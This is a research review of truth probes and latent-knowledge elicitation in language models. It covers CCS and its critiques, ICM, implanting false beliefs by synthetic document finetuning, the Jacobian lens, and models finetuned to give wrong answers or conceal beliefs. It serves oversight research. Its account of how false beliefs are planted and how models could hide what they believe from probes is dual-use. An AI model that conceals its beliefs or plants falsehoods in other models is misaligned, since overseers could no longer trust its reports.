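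A linear probe then converts each normalised vector into a number p between 0 and 1. With no labels to fit, training instead minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

consistency = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]²

confidence = min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The consistency term is 0 when the two values add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving 0.5 to every text, so the confidence term favours probes that give one text in each pair a value near 0.

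Suppose a probe gives the "Yes" text about Sydney 0.9 and the "No" text 0.2. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. A probe that gave both texts 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25. To get an answer, CCS averages p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), here (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. This is above 0.5, so the answer is "Yes". That answer is wrong, but the loss doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

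*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) explains that these values aren't the model's credences. A probe that gives the two texts 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, while one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore favours extreme values even if the model is unsure. At best, the probe shows which answer the model accepts.

The researcher still has to decide whether high values mean "true" or "false", because the loss is the same either way. Burns and colleagues tried both options on the test set and reported the more accurate one, so no probe could score below 50%. This step uses the correct answers, and it can misrepresent a model that is usually wrong. Suppose a probe reads beliefs perfectly, but the model is wrong about 60% of the questions. The more accurate option then reverses every reading, so the probe scores 60% but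 its outputs are the opposite of the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann describe a similar case, in which someone forecasts share prices well by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong.

Burns and colleagues also suggest a way to choose which side of the probe means "true" without using any answers. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one should be true and the other false, so the claim that both are true should be false. The side where the probe puts that claim is then the "false" side. This requires only that the model's beliefs are coherent, so it could work even if many of them are false.

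### What Burns and colleagues found

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, with tasks including judging film reviews and answering questions about a passage. Their averages exclude one model, T0, because it had trained on nine of the datasets. CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment that made them choose each answer equally often. A supervised probe reached 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS also varied less across prompt wordings, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for the direct answers.

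They then tried to make the models answer wrongly by starting each prompt with absurd answers to other questions, for instance that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Most models were largely unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A footnote reports that correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have disrupted UnifiedQA's answers more than the falsehoods did. This weakens the evidence that the model knew the answer and said something else.

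Burns and colleagues use "know" in a way that fits both readings of latent knowledge. Their stated goal is to answer each question correctly, and they score CCS by its accuracy, which fits the factive reading. But they also describe CCS as a search for a model's internal "beliefs" or "knowledge", putting both words in quotation marks and not distinguishing between them. They note that CCS needs a model that can evaluate whether a text is true and actually does so. For such a model, the two readings rarely differ.

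### Why the loss can't single out truth

The two terms of the loss depend only on the values the probe gives to the texts. If we exchange p(x+) and p(x−) for any one question, their sum and the smaller of the two stay the same, so the loss is unchanged, but the answer switches between "yes" and "no". We can do this for each question separately, so 2ⁿ sets of answers to n questions have the same loss. For 20 questions, that is more than a million sets. Only one of them is entirely true, and a coherent set of false beliefs can have the same loss.

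*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can reach a loss of exactly 0 by tracking any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. The probe with p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h has this loss, and its answer to each question is h. The paper's second theorem shows that, under a slightly corrected version of the loss, one can change any probe's answers to any others without affecting its loss.

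The theorems prove that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but a linear probe may be unable to compute those functions. For example, a model's activations may contain no direction for an even number of letters, in which case CCS can't find one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this. Burns and colleagues had argued only that few features *in a language model* are likely to be as consistent as truth, and the theorems don't refute that claim.

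Levinstein and Herrmann argue that even stricter tests of coherence couldn't isolate truth. For a sentence x and any property P, such as being widely believed, the laws of probability imply that

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1.

They conclude that a probe could detect "true and commonly believed" instead of "true". This example is weaker than it seems, because CCS compares x with its negation. Suppose most people wrongly think that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A probe for "true and commonly believed" should give a low value both to "Sydney is the capital", which is false, and to "Sydney is not the capital", which is not commonly believed. This violates the consistency condition. A probe for "commonly believed" would satisfy it by giving the first statement a high value and the second a low one. The condition can therefore exclude some alternatives to truth,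 but not the opinions of the majority or of anyone else whose beliefs are consistent.

### Tests on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested CCS on LLaMA 30B, using short statements about science and companies paired with their negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes had very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013 in the three layers they report, but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. In one layer, the probe's average output was 0.990 for statements without "not" and 0.012 for statements with it. This probe had learned to detect negation, which always differs between the two statements in a pair. In another layer, the probe had found a different feature, also unrelated to truth.

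The first result was possible despite normalisation because the reported probes had a hidden layer of 100 units, which let them use differences between the two groups other than their averages. A linear probe could not have separated the groups completely, because subtracting each group's mean gives the probe's score before the final σ the same average in both groups. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the loss than against the linear version of CCS.

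Supervised probes also did badly on negation. Levinstein and Herrmann trained several on ordinary statements about other subjects. These probes classified about 81% to 83% of the scientific facts correctly, but only 37% to 41% of the negated ones. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%.

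### Whose opinion the probe reports

Farquhar and colleagues examined which features unsupervised methods find in practice. They tested CCS, k-means clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most. In one experiment, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Both texts in a pair ended in the same word, so the word didn't distinguish them. A probe could still achieve a low loss by giving high values to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed". With the model Chinchilla-70B, accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to about 50%. PCA and k-means classified the added words accurately, as did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights.

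A more realistic version added to each review the opinion of a character called Alice, which was randomly positive or negative. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly at predicting the sentiment of the review itself. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was similarly clear only when Alice expressed her view several times.

It's unclear whether these probes detected Alice's opinion as an opinion. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a probe could get the same result by checking whether the last word, "positive" or "negative", matched the word in Alice's statement. The prompt also included a statement that everyone always copies Alice, and it ended with a speaker giving an opinion on the review. A model that predicts text well should predict that this speaker will agree with her, so the probe might have detected which answer was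 likely to come next.

Another experiment only implied Alice's opinion of the text. In a few worked examples, she identified each text's topic correctly unless the text was about a company. She deliberately answered wrongly on those because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they still did well on other topics. PCA and k-means remained accurate in this experiment.

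The wording of the prompt mattered even without a distracting opinion. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the methods did better with Chinchilla when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid myths. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge wouldn't depend on such instructions. But the instruction might also change whether the model evaluates the claims at all, which Burns and colleagues set as a condition for CCS.

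Burns has suggested that a model may have only a few truth-like features, in which case researchers could list them and identify the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing what political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs could be largely coherent. The loss doesn't indicate whose beliefs a probe has found, so researchers face the same difficulty whether they want the truth or only the model's beliefs, true or false.

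### Unsupervised methods since 2025

Schouten and Bloem tested which term of the CCS loss accounts for its accuracy, on five datasets where CCS performed well with Llama-2-7b. Average accuracy was between 81% and 100% with only the confidence term, and between 60% and 70% with only the consistency term, which expresses the logical idea behind CCS. They found that the confidence term favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. This helps explain why CCS tends to find prominent features, and why Farquhar and colleagues found that its answers often agreed with those of PCA, which doesn't use consistency.

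Schouten and Bloem replaced the loss with a calculation that ranks directions. If a feature has opposite values in the two members of a pair, adding their vectors cancels it, so they looked for the directions in which this addition reduces the variation most. If the pairs differ in only one feature, one direction should stand out. In COPA, a dataset where the model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event, two stood out. The first appeared to represent whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second identified the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS probe. The calculation can therefore show that there is more than one candidate, but Schouten and Bloem needed examples and known answers to choose between them.

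Coherence helps even less in deciding whether a model's views are acceptable. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, apply CCS to pairs such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". They measure whether a model's values for the two statements are consistent, and recognise that a model could consistently favour the harmful one. They describe what CCS reveals as "latent beliefs", but also write of "latent harmful knowledge". When the harmful statement is false, that second phrase makes sense only if "knowledge" can be false.

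Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a stronger form of coherence, called internal coherence maximization (ICM). Instead of fitting a probe, ICM searches for a set of true/false labels that maximises

α × (how well the model predicts each label from all the others) − (number of logical contradictions).

The constant α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is the sum of the log-probabilities the model gives to the labels, which is high when the labels follow a single concept the model recognises. Wen and colleagues then train the model on the labels the search finds.

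| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K (checking solutions to school mathematics problems) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

The TruthfulQA result suggests that the labels didn't simply follow popular opinion, although Wen and colleagues couldn't rule out that the model had seen the test questions in training. They also found that the ICM labels, when used as examples in prompts, led to considerably better performance than equally accurate labels with random errors. They suspect that the ICM labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the errors in these labels may partly reflect what the model takes to be true.

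However, ICM relies on the model's predicted labels, so it protects less well than an activation probe against a model that conceals what it believes. It also fails when the desired concept isn't prominent. When Wen and colleagues secretly decided that poems mentioning the sun were better, ICM did no better than chance at picking the better of two poems. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such methods and proves a result about their worst-case accuracy, but that result applies to a full training process that also includes some labels.

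*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested CCS, PCA, a relative of ICM that needs less compute, and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models under less favourable conditions, and found none of them reliable. On statements by politicians and other public figures, for example, most methods detected political leaning even when the model was asked whether the statement was factually correct.

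Another of their tests used training sets in which most or all of the examples were correct. Such sets are a particular problem for CCS because of its normalisation. If "Yes" is the right answer to every training question, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false. Subtracting each group's average then removes the difference in truth along with the difference in wording. A researcher without labels can't tell whether the training set is balanced.

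Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with political value judgments. A method should ideally give the value judgments intermediate scores, but CCS has no obvious way to do this because its confidence term pushes scores toward the extremes for every pair. They then tried combining several unsupervised predictors, hoping that at least one would track the right concept. They also tried adding labeled examples from an easier task. Both approaches helped only in part. Even if one of the predictors tracks the model's beliefs, someone still has to identify it.

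## Probes on models trained to believe something false

When a language model gives a wrong answer, it may believe the answer or only be guessing, which makes such mistakes hard to use for testing a truth probe. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by training a model to believe a chosen falsehood, then applying a probe trained only on ordinary facts. The probe should label the falsehood true if it tracks the model's beliefs and false if it tracks the truth.

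Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Llama 3.3 70B in *Believe It or Not*. They implanted 24 falsehoods, one at a time, including that professional bakers recommend baking cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

### Four kinds of falsehood, three ways to implant them

Some falsehoods are much harder to implant than others, so Slocum and colleagues sorted the falsehoods they used by how strongly each one conflicted with what the model had already learned. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends.

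| Kind | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

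They classed the cake claim as egregious, along with the claim that the Berlin Wall was an invention of Western intelligence services. For each falsehood, they used a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true, because a bare claim leaves too much open. The claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, leaves open whether a year is still the same length.

Slocum and colleagues then compared three methods of implanting the claims. The simplest, prompting, leaves the model's weights unchanged. Another language model wrote 20 system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation), each meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. Mechanistic editing changes the weights directly to replace one stored association with another, such as "350°F" with "450°F" as the best temperature for baking a cake. Each edit can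 hold only a short claim, so they broke the long descriptions into single sentences.

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) is closer to how a model first learns. A language model writes thousands of varied documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, that all treat the false claim as true. The model under test then learns to predict their text. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. Training on paraphrases of a single description instead of varied documents worked about as well for direct questions, but it made the model much less likely to apply the claim elsewhere.

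Before looking at activations, the researchers tested how the models behaved. They asked the cake models to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. None of these requests mentions the implanted claim, but a model that accepted it should answer differently. The prompted models and the SDF models generally applied the implanted claims in such tasks, though less often when the claims were egregious. The mechanistically edited models mostly did not apply them.

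The prompted and SDF models responded differently when challenged. In one test, Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted models then gave the implanted answer much less often, and the SDF models only slightly less often. In another test, a second language model argued against the false claim over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while SDF models often argued back and cited details from the invented world.

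### What a probe trained on ordinary facts reports

The probe was a logistic regression on the layer 35 activations at the last token. Slocum and colleagues trained it on 200 true and false statements from DBpedia, a database of facts about real entities. Each statement describes an entity, such as a defunct Colombian airline, then gives two possible categories and an answer. The statement is true if the answer is the right category. None of the statements concern the false beliefs trained into the model, such as those about cakes or gravity. They fitted the probe to the altered model's activations rather than the original model's, and checked that it also worked on the simple statements of Marks and Tegmark.

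They then applied the probe to multiple-choice questions about the implanted claim. Each question gave two statements, one with the implanted answer and one with the real one. A question counted as showing implanted belief only if the probe labeled the implanted answer true and the real answer false. For example, if the probe did this on 30 of 40 questions about cakes, the rate would be 75%. A probe that labeled each statement true or false at random would score about 25%, so a high rate is unlikely to come from noise.

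For both SDF and prompting, the rate was high for most of the falsehoods, except the most egregious. The probe gave the belief reader's answer in the cells of the earlier four-cell table where the model is mistaken.

This is good evidence that training a probe on true labels isn't enough to make it track truth. Training a model doesn't change the right temperature for baking a cake, so the change in the probe's readings must come from the model. The result for egregious claims is also roughly what one would expect if the probe tracked the model's beliefs, since SDF models held these claims less firmly. For example, the model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the errors in a passage about the law.

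The result depends partly on the format of the questions. When the claims appeared in conversational answers instead of multiple-choice ones, the probe's readings matched the implanted claims only moderately. The probe also labeled many of the falsehoods true in the original model, which had not been trained to accept them. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe works less well on conversational text.

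### Claims that come from a prompt

When models were prompted to believe false claims, the probe classified most of the claims as true, but the models abandoned them under pressure. Slocum and colleagues conclude from this behaviour that the models did not genuinely believe the claims. If they are right, the probe was detecting something other than belief.

The probe may have been detecting which answer the model was about to give. In the DBpedia questions, the right category is nearly always the one a capable model would choose, so "true" and "the answer the model favours" are almost the same label. Jayabahu describes this aliasing. A persuasive system prompt makes "450°F" the likely answer whether or not it changes what the model believes.

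Alternatively, the prompt may have changed the model's belief for as long as it was there. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's model Gemini, in a system prompt, that it was Qwen, another company's model. It was then very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, although strong evidence could do it. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They take this as a sign that a prompt can sometimes change a model's beliefs, at least about itself.

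People can also be talked into something in the morning and out of it by the afternoon, and it would be odd to deny that they believed it in between. On this account, the probe correctly detected a shallow belief in the prompted model.

Slocum and colleagues also probed the models while instructing them to scrutinise their beliefs. The readings fell more for prompted claims than for SDF claims, as the models' answers had. This result fits two explanations: the probe may have tracked a belief that the instruction weakened, or it may have tracked the answer the model was about to give. Either way, a single reading is a poor guide to what a model will maintain. An overseer who needs to know that should take readings under several prompts, including one that invites doubt.

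### A stricter probe

A probe trained on ordinary facts may miss a difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge because it was not trained to separate them. Slocum and colleagues therefore built a probe to find such a difference. They implanted 20 falsehoods and 20 truths into a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a linear probe on the activations at layer 15 to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining topic, and repeated this for each topic.

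So when the topic under test was an implanted falsehood, the probe had already been trained on 19 others labeled "false". The implanted truths served as a control. Without them, the probe could have succeeded just by detecting that a claim came from synthetic documents.

The stricter probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. It missed all the SDF claims about events after the cutoff, and three of the five about events before it. Slocum and colleagues describe the missed claims as linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge, which is slightly stronger than the experiment supports. A direction learned from the other 59 topics failed to pick out the claim about Dustin Johnson, for example, but a direction specific to that claim might, as might a probe at another layer. But an overseer who didn't already know the answer would have no way to find that direction.

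The falsehoods that the stricter probe detected may not support the factive reading of latent knowledge. Slocum and colleagues warn that a model may represent an implanted claim differently from genuine knowledge without disbelieving it. The difference could come from some quirk of the training documents. So even if the probe detects that 450°F was an implanted claim, the model that recommends it may not still have the right temperature somewhere in its activations.

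The researchers examined their probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large number of separate features, many of which people can interpret. Some of the features that counted towards "false" were unsurprising, such as one active on conspiracy theories and another on false claims about geography. Another was active on hypothetical questions, such as what would happen if a pitcher threw a baseball at 90% of the speed of light. Features for what is normal or conventional counted towards "true". The synthetic documents used words like "surprising" and "unexpected" far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have been picking up the documents' tone.

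*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that traces of finetuning can appear even when a model reads unrelated text. The researchers ran finetuned models and their originals on random web text and compared the activations on the first few tokens. For a small model trained on false claims about baking, the difference decoded into words such as "culinary", although the web text had nothing to do with food. When they added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about cakes. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of these traces, but the researchers couldn't be sure that no other problems remained.

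Slocum and colleagues also trained the stricter probe without the implanted truths, which allowed it to use any mark of synthetic training. It then classified more of the claims about events before the cutoff as false, but it still largely classified two of them, and all the claims about later events, as true. Some of the probe's success can therefore come from signs of how a claim got into the model. Slocum and colleagues point out that a sufficiently intelligent model that knew about SDF might also use these signs to work out that the claim was false, but the probe would give much the same reading whether or not the model had done so.

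### Looking for words of doubt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used an instrument that doesn't learn from true and false labels. The Jacobian lens estimates which words a model's activations are pushing it towards, even if it never writes them. For the activations h at layer l, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = U · norm(J_l h).

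J_l is a matrix that approximates how a small change in h would change the activations at the model's last layer. The model's usual final steps, a normalisation and the matrix U, then convert the result into token scores. Sutradhar and Roger fitted the lens on 24 general texts. They took the ten highest-scoring tokens and counted how many were on a list of English and Chinese words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". They averaged this count over layers 16 to 28 of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B.

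The researchers put a one-sentence claim inside a tag in the system prompt and took the probe reading just after the model had processed the claim, before any question. Each SDF model in the table was trained on documents about a single falsehood.

| Model | Claim in the prompt | Average number of falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
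| SDF model | The falsehood it trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF model | A falsehood that another SDF model trained on | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned model | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned model | False | 0.013 |

The original model represented a prompted falsehood as false, with the lens showing about one falsity word for every two readings, compared with almost none for true claims. After SDF, the rate for the implanted falsehood was as low as the original model's rate for a true claim. The lens results therefore match those of the layer-35 probe for SDF but seem to differ from them for prompting.

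The research focused mainly on the prompt-conditioned model. SDF requires a new round of training for each falsehood, so Sutradhar and Roger wanted one model that would accept any claim in the tag. They trained it on documents about roughly a thousand claims, mostly false, and placed the relevant claim before each document. The model often acted on falsehoods it had not seen in training, and the lens showed almost no sign that the model registered them as false.

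Its behaviour fits these readings. When a user twice told the models that the claim was wrong, the original model asserted it throughout in 0.6% of conversations, and the prompt-conditioned model did so in 47%. Within the prompt-conditioned model, however, a claim's lens reading did not predict how often the model maintained it (correlation 0.03). After further training that rewarded the model for acting on the claim without citing the prompt, the correlation was −0.37, so the model was less likely to maintain claims whose readings had more falsity words. The lens was thus much better at distinguishing a model that rejects prompted falsehoods from one that accepts them than at ranking a single model's beliefs by how firmly it held them.

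A low reading may also reflect a general loss of scepticism. Sutradhar and Roger put false statements from Marks and Tegmark into the system prompt without the tag. The original model averaged 1.74 falsity words, while the trained models averaged between 0.31 and 0.34, even though they were not told to accept these statements. Refitting the lens to each trained model did not change the main results, so the lens had probably not stopped working. In a separate test on invented names, such as the "Ondari River", the original model gave an average probability of 0.8% that the thing was real, compared with 34% for models trained on a single falsehood with SDF. SDF therefore makes a model more willing to accept things it has never heard of, which is different from giving it one false belief.

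### Why the probe and the lens may disagree

Slocum and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model with the most effective of 20 prompts that a language model had written to persuade, whereas Sutradhar and Roger tested an 8-billion-parameter model with a single sentence. A long, persuasive prompt might change a large model's beliefs while a single sentence fails to change a small model's.

The lens and the probe also measured the model at different moments. The lens readings in the table come from when the model reads the claim, and the probe's from when it gives an answer, so both could be accurate for the same model. Similarly, someone who reads on a quiz sheet that cakes bake at 450°F may think it is a misprint, then tick "450°F" a minute later because that seems to be the expected answer. Sutradhar and Roger did find a similar contrast when they averaged the lens readings over a whole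 response, but they tested the original model on a response that the prompt-conditioned model had written. The original model may have registered the response as false partly because it would not have written it.

The probe and the lens also measure different things. The probe sorts two answers into true and false, so a slight preference for one of them can be enough. The lens counts words from a list that includes "confusion" and "contradiction". Those words could appear when a model detects that a claim conflicts with its training, even if it then treats the claim as true. A model could also treat a claim as false without any of the listed words appearing in the top ten.

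For ordinary prompted claims, the lens results fit the models' behaviour better, because models in both studies tended to abandon such claims when someone pushed back. This is reason to doubt that the probe detected a settled belief, but it doesn't establish that the lens detects one. Using the probe and the lens on the same model, prompts and tokens would show how much of the difference between their results comes from the instruments.

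### How to check that a belief is there

All these experiments assume that researchers can tell when they have implanted a belief. Smith and colleagues had hoped to finetune a known belief into a model and then take it as given. They came to think that this doesn't avoid the difficulty of telling what a model believes, because the methods for checking whether SDF has worked are essentially the same as those for checking whether any model has any belief.

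The circularity objection is most serious for anyone who uses the work of Slocum and colleagues to validate truth probes. They count three things as signs that a model deeply believes a claim: it applies the claim widely, it maintains the claim when challenged, and its activations for the claim, as measured by probes, resemble those for known truths. It would be circular to use the probe's result as evidence that the model believes the claim, and then use that belief as evidence that the probe detects beliefs correctly.

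A researcher can avoid this circularity by using only behaviour to establish that the model holds the belief. The probe's reading is then separate evidence, which could have turned out differently. But this requires the interpretationist view, which Smith and colleagues share, that behaviour can settle whether a model believes something. People who think belief requires a particular kind of internal state will not accept the behavioural tests as sufficient, however many a model passes.

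A model's behaviour can also leave its beliefs unclear. The model that used the inverse cube law in its calculations but rejected it in a critique didn't consistently treat the law as true or as false. We can't call a probe's result in that case a mistake without first deciding what the model believes.

SDF models also don't seem to acquire their beliefs as a careful reader would. Slocum and colleagues began every training document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The model could recognise such documents as unreliable when asked, yet training on them implanted the more plausible claims about as well as training without the notice. A person who came to accept a claim by reading thousands of pages marked "false" would seem to have been conditioned rather than persuaded. But people also pick up beliefs from sources they know to be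 unreliable, so acquiring a state this way doesn't show that it isn't a belief.

Implanting a claim still has an advantage over waiting for a natural mistake, even if the objection is sound. The researcher knows what the model answered beforehand, can compare the probe's readings before and after, and can implant true claims in the same way to serve as a control. With these comparisons, the researcher can show that the readings change along with the model's assertions and actions, without assuming that the probe detects beliefs. The comparisons can't show whether a belief changed or only a shallower readiness to give certain answers.

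The check is harder when a model conceals what it believes, which is the situation ELK was meant for. Smith and colleagues note that if researchers implant a belief and then train the model to hide it, the model no longer shows the behaviour that would have confirmed the belief was there. They suggest choosing beliefs that affect more than what the model says about them. For instance, a model can learn that its user is a particular gender and avoid revealing this directly, but still adapt its answers to it. Similarly, a model might deny that cakes bake at 450°F but set that temperature when it writes code for an oven.

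## Probes on models that give wrong answers

The experiments with implanted falsehoods suggest that a truth probe's readings change along with what the model asserts. But researchers have also reported many cases in which a model gives a wrong answer and a probe on its activations gives the right one. For example, a model might answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia while a probe favours "Canberra". Such cases could be taken to show that the probe detects the truth and that latent knowledge has to be true.

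When a model gives a wrong answer and a probe favours the right one, this shows that the probe tracks truth rather than belief only if the model believes its answer. If the model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia but says "Sydney" for some other reason, a probe that tracks truth and a probe that tracks belief would both favour Canberra.

### Models finetuned to err

In 2023, Mallen and colleagues finetuned "quirky" models to give wrong answers in some contexts. They wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and labeled each question twice, once correctly and once by a fixed rule that is often wrong. In the addition set, the rule increases the first digit of the sum by one, so 34 + 25 = 69 is labeled true and 34 + 25 = 59 is labeled false. They finetuned each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow the wrong rule when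 "Bob" appeared. They finetuned eight base models, of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each set separately, which produced 96 quirky models.

They then trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The correct answer and the model's output match on Alice's prompts but not on Bob's, so a probe that had learned to predict the output would give the model's wrong answers on Bob's prompts. Probes on middle layers usually kept giving the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes gave the model's wrong answer.

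The measure of success was the share of a performance gap that the probe recovered:

share recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on the wrong labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of one trained on correct labels in Alice's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap.

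These results are good evidence that a model's activations can contain the right answer while the model gives a wrong one. They don't show whether the probes detect truth or the model's beliefs, because the concealed answers were correct by design. The models had learned arithmetic and geography in their original training, and the finetuning with Alice rewarded them for using that knowledge, so a probe that detected only their beliefs would have done just as well. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need questions that the model gets wrong even with Alice, so that the belief it conceals from Bob is false. The ceiling of 0.87 suggests that there were some such questions, but Mallen and colleagues did not analyse them separately.

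In four of the sets, it isn't clear that the model's answers for Bob were wrong. The model is asked, for example, whether Bob *thinks* a city is in the Northern hemisphere. If Bob consistently decides this by longitude, "yes" may be the right answer for a city in the Southern hemisphere. The model would then be reporting Bob's opinion correctly while the probe detects the city's actual location.

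Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on the wrong labels in Bob's prompts and tested them on Alice's prompts. These probes did not follow the model's output either. The activations may therefore contain both answers whichever name appears. If so, the training labels determine which answer a probe detects.

### Mistakes that nobody trained into the model

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) studied ordinary mistakes by two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In one example, the model gave a high probability to "yes" when asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, while a probe favoured "no". Some earlier researchers had compared such disagreements to lying, but Liu and colleagues sorted them by how confident the model and the probe were.

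In *confabulation*, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In cases labeled "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. In *heterogeneity*, the probe is more accurate on some questions and the model's own answers are more accurate on others.

"Deception" is the only kind of disagreement between probe and model that looks like a model representing the truth but outputting something else. It made up a significant share of disagreements on only one of the three datasets, CREAK, a set of crowdsourced true and false claims, and the probe also made many errors there. On the other two datasets, nearly all the disagreements were of other kinds, and the model was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse.

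| Dataset | GPT2-XL's answers | Probe on GPT2-XL | GPT-J's answers | Probe on GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (questions from web searches) | 61.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 76.1% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK (factual claims) | 51.1% | 63.5% | 50.4% | 71.0% |

Liu and colleagues also took a weighted average of the probe's probability and the model's. The average was more accurate than the probe alone in four of the six cases, and reached 90.5% for GPT-J on SciQ. The model's answers therefore contained correct information that the probe had missed, which is hard to explain if the probe reads the model's real beliefs and the answers merely conceal them.

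On CREAK, the models did barely better than chance. Liu and colleagues used one prompt wording per experiment and thought better wordings probably existed, especially for CREAK. Many of the cases they counted as "deception" may therefore be due to a poor prompt.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, sets of premises and asked it whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, but a linear probe trained on other argument structures distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

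Villuri and colleagues then looked at the scores from which the model chooses its answer. The model answers "YES" whenever m, the score for "YES" minus the score for "NO", is above 0. This was the case for every conclusion, but m tended to be higher for the valid ones (AUROC 0.887). When they instead required m to exceed about 2.93, a threshold they fitted on other argument structures, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

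So most of what the probe found was already in the model's output scores, but a badly placed threshold kept it from showing in the answers. Training the model to please people didn't cause this, because the model also answered "YES" almost every time before instruction training. Its answers were the same whatever the conclusion, so they are poor evidence that it believed all 1,200 conclusions were valid, a false belief that the probe could have contradicted.

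The larger Qwen3-4B answered 93.2% of the same questions correctly, so its 82 errors are better candidates for real mistakes. The probe was right about 52 of them, or 63.4%. Random guessing would get 52 or more right only about one time in a hundred, so the activations contained some information that the answers didn't reflect. But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, so it also got about 30 questions wrong that the model answered correctly. The probe therefore looks more like a second imperfect reading of the evidence behind the model's answers than a reading of concealed truth. The two readings would disagree when that evidence is close to balanced.

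### Right answers that a model never gives

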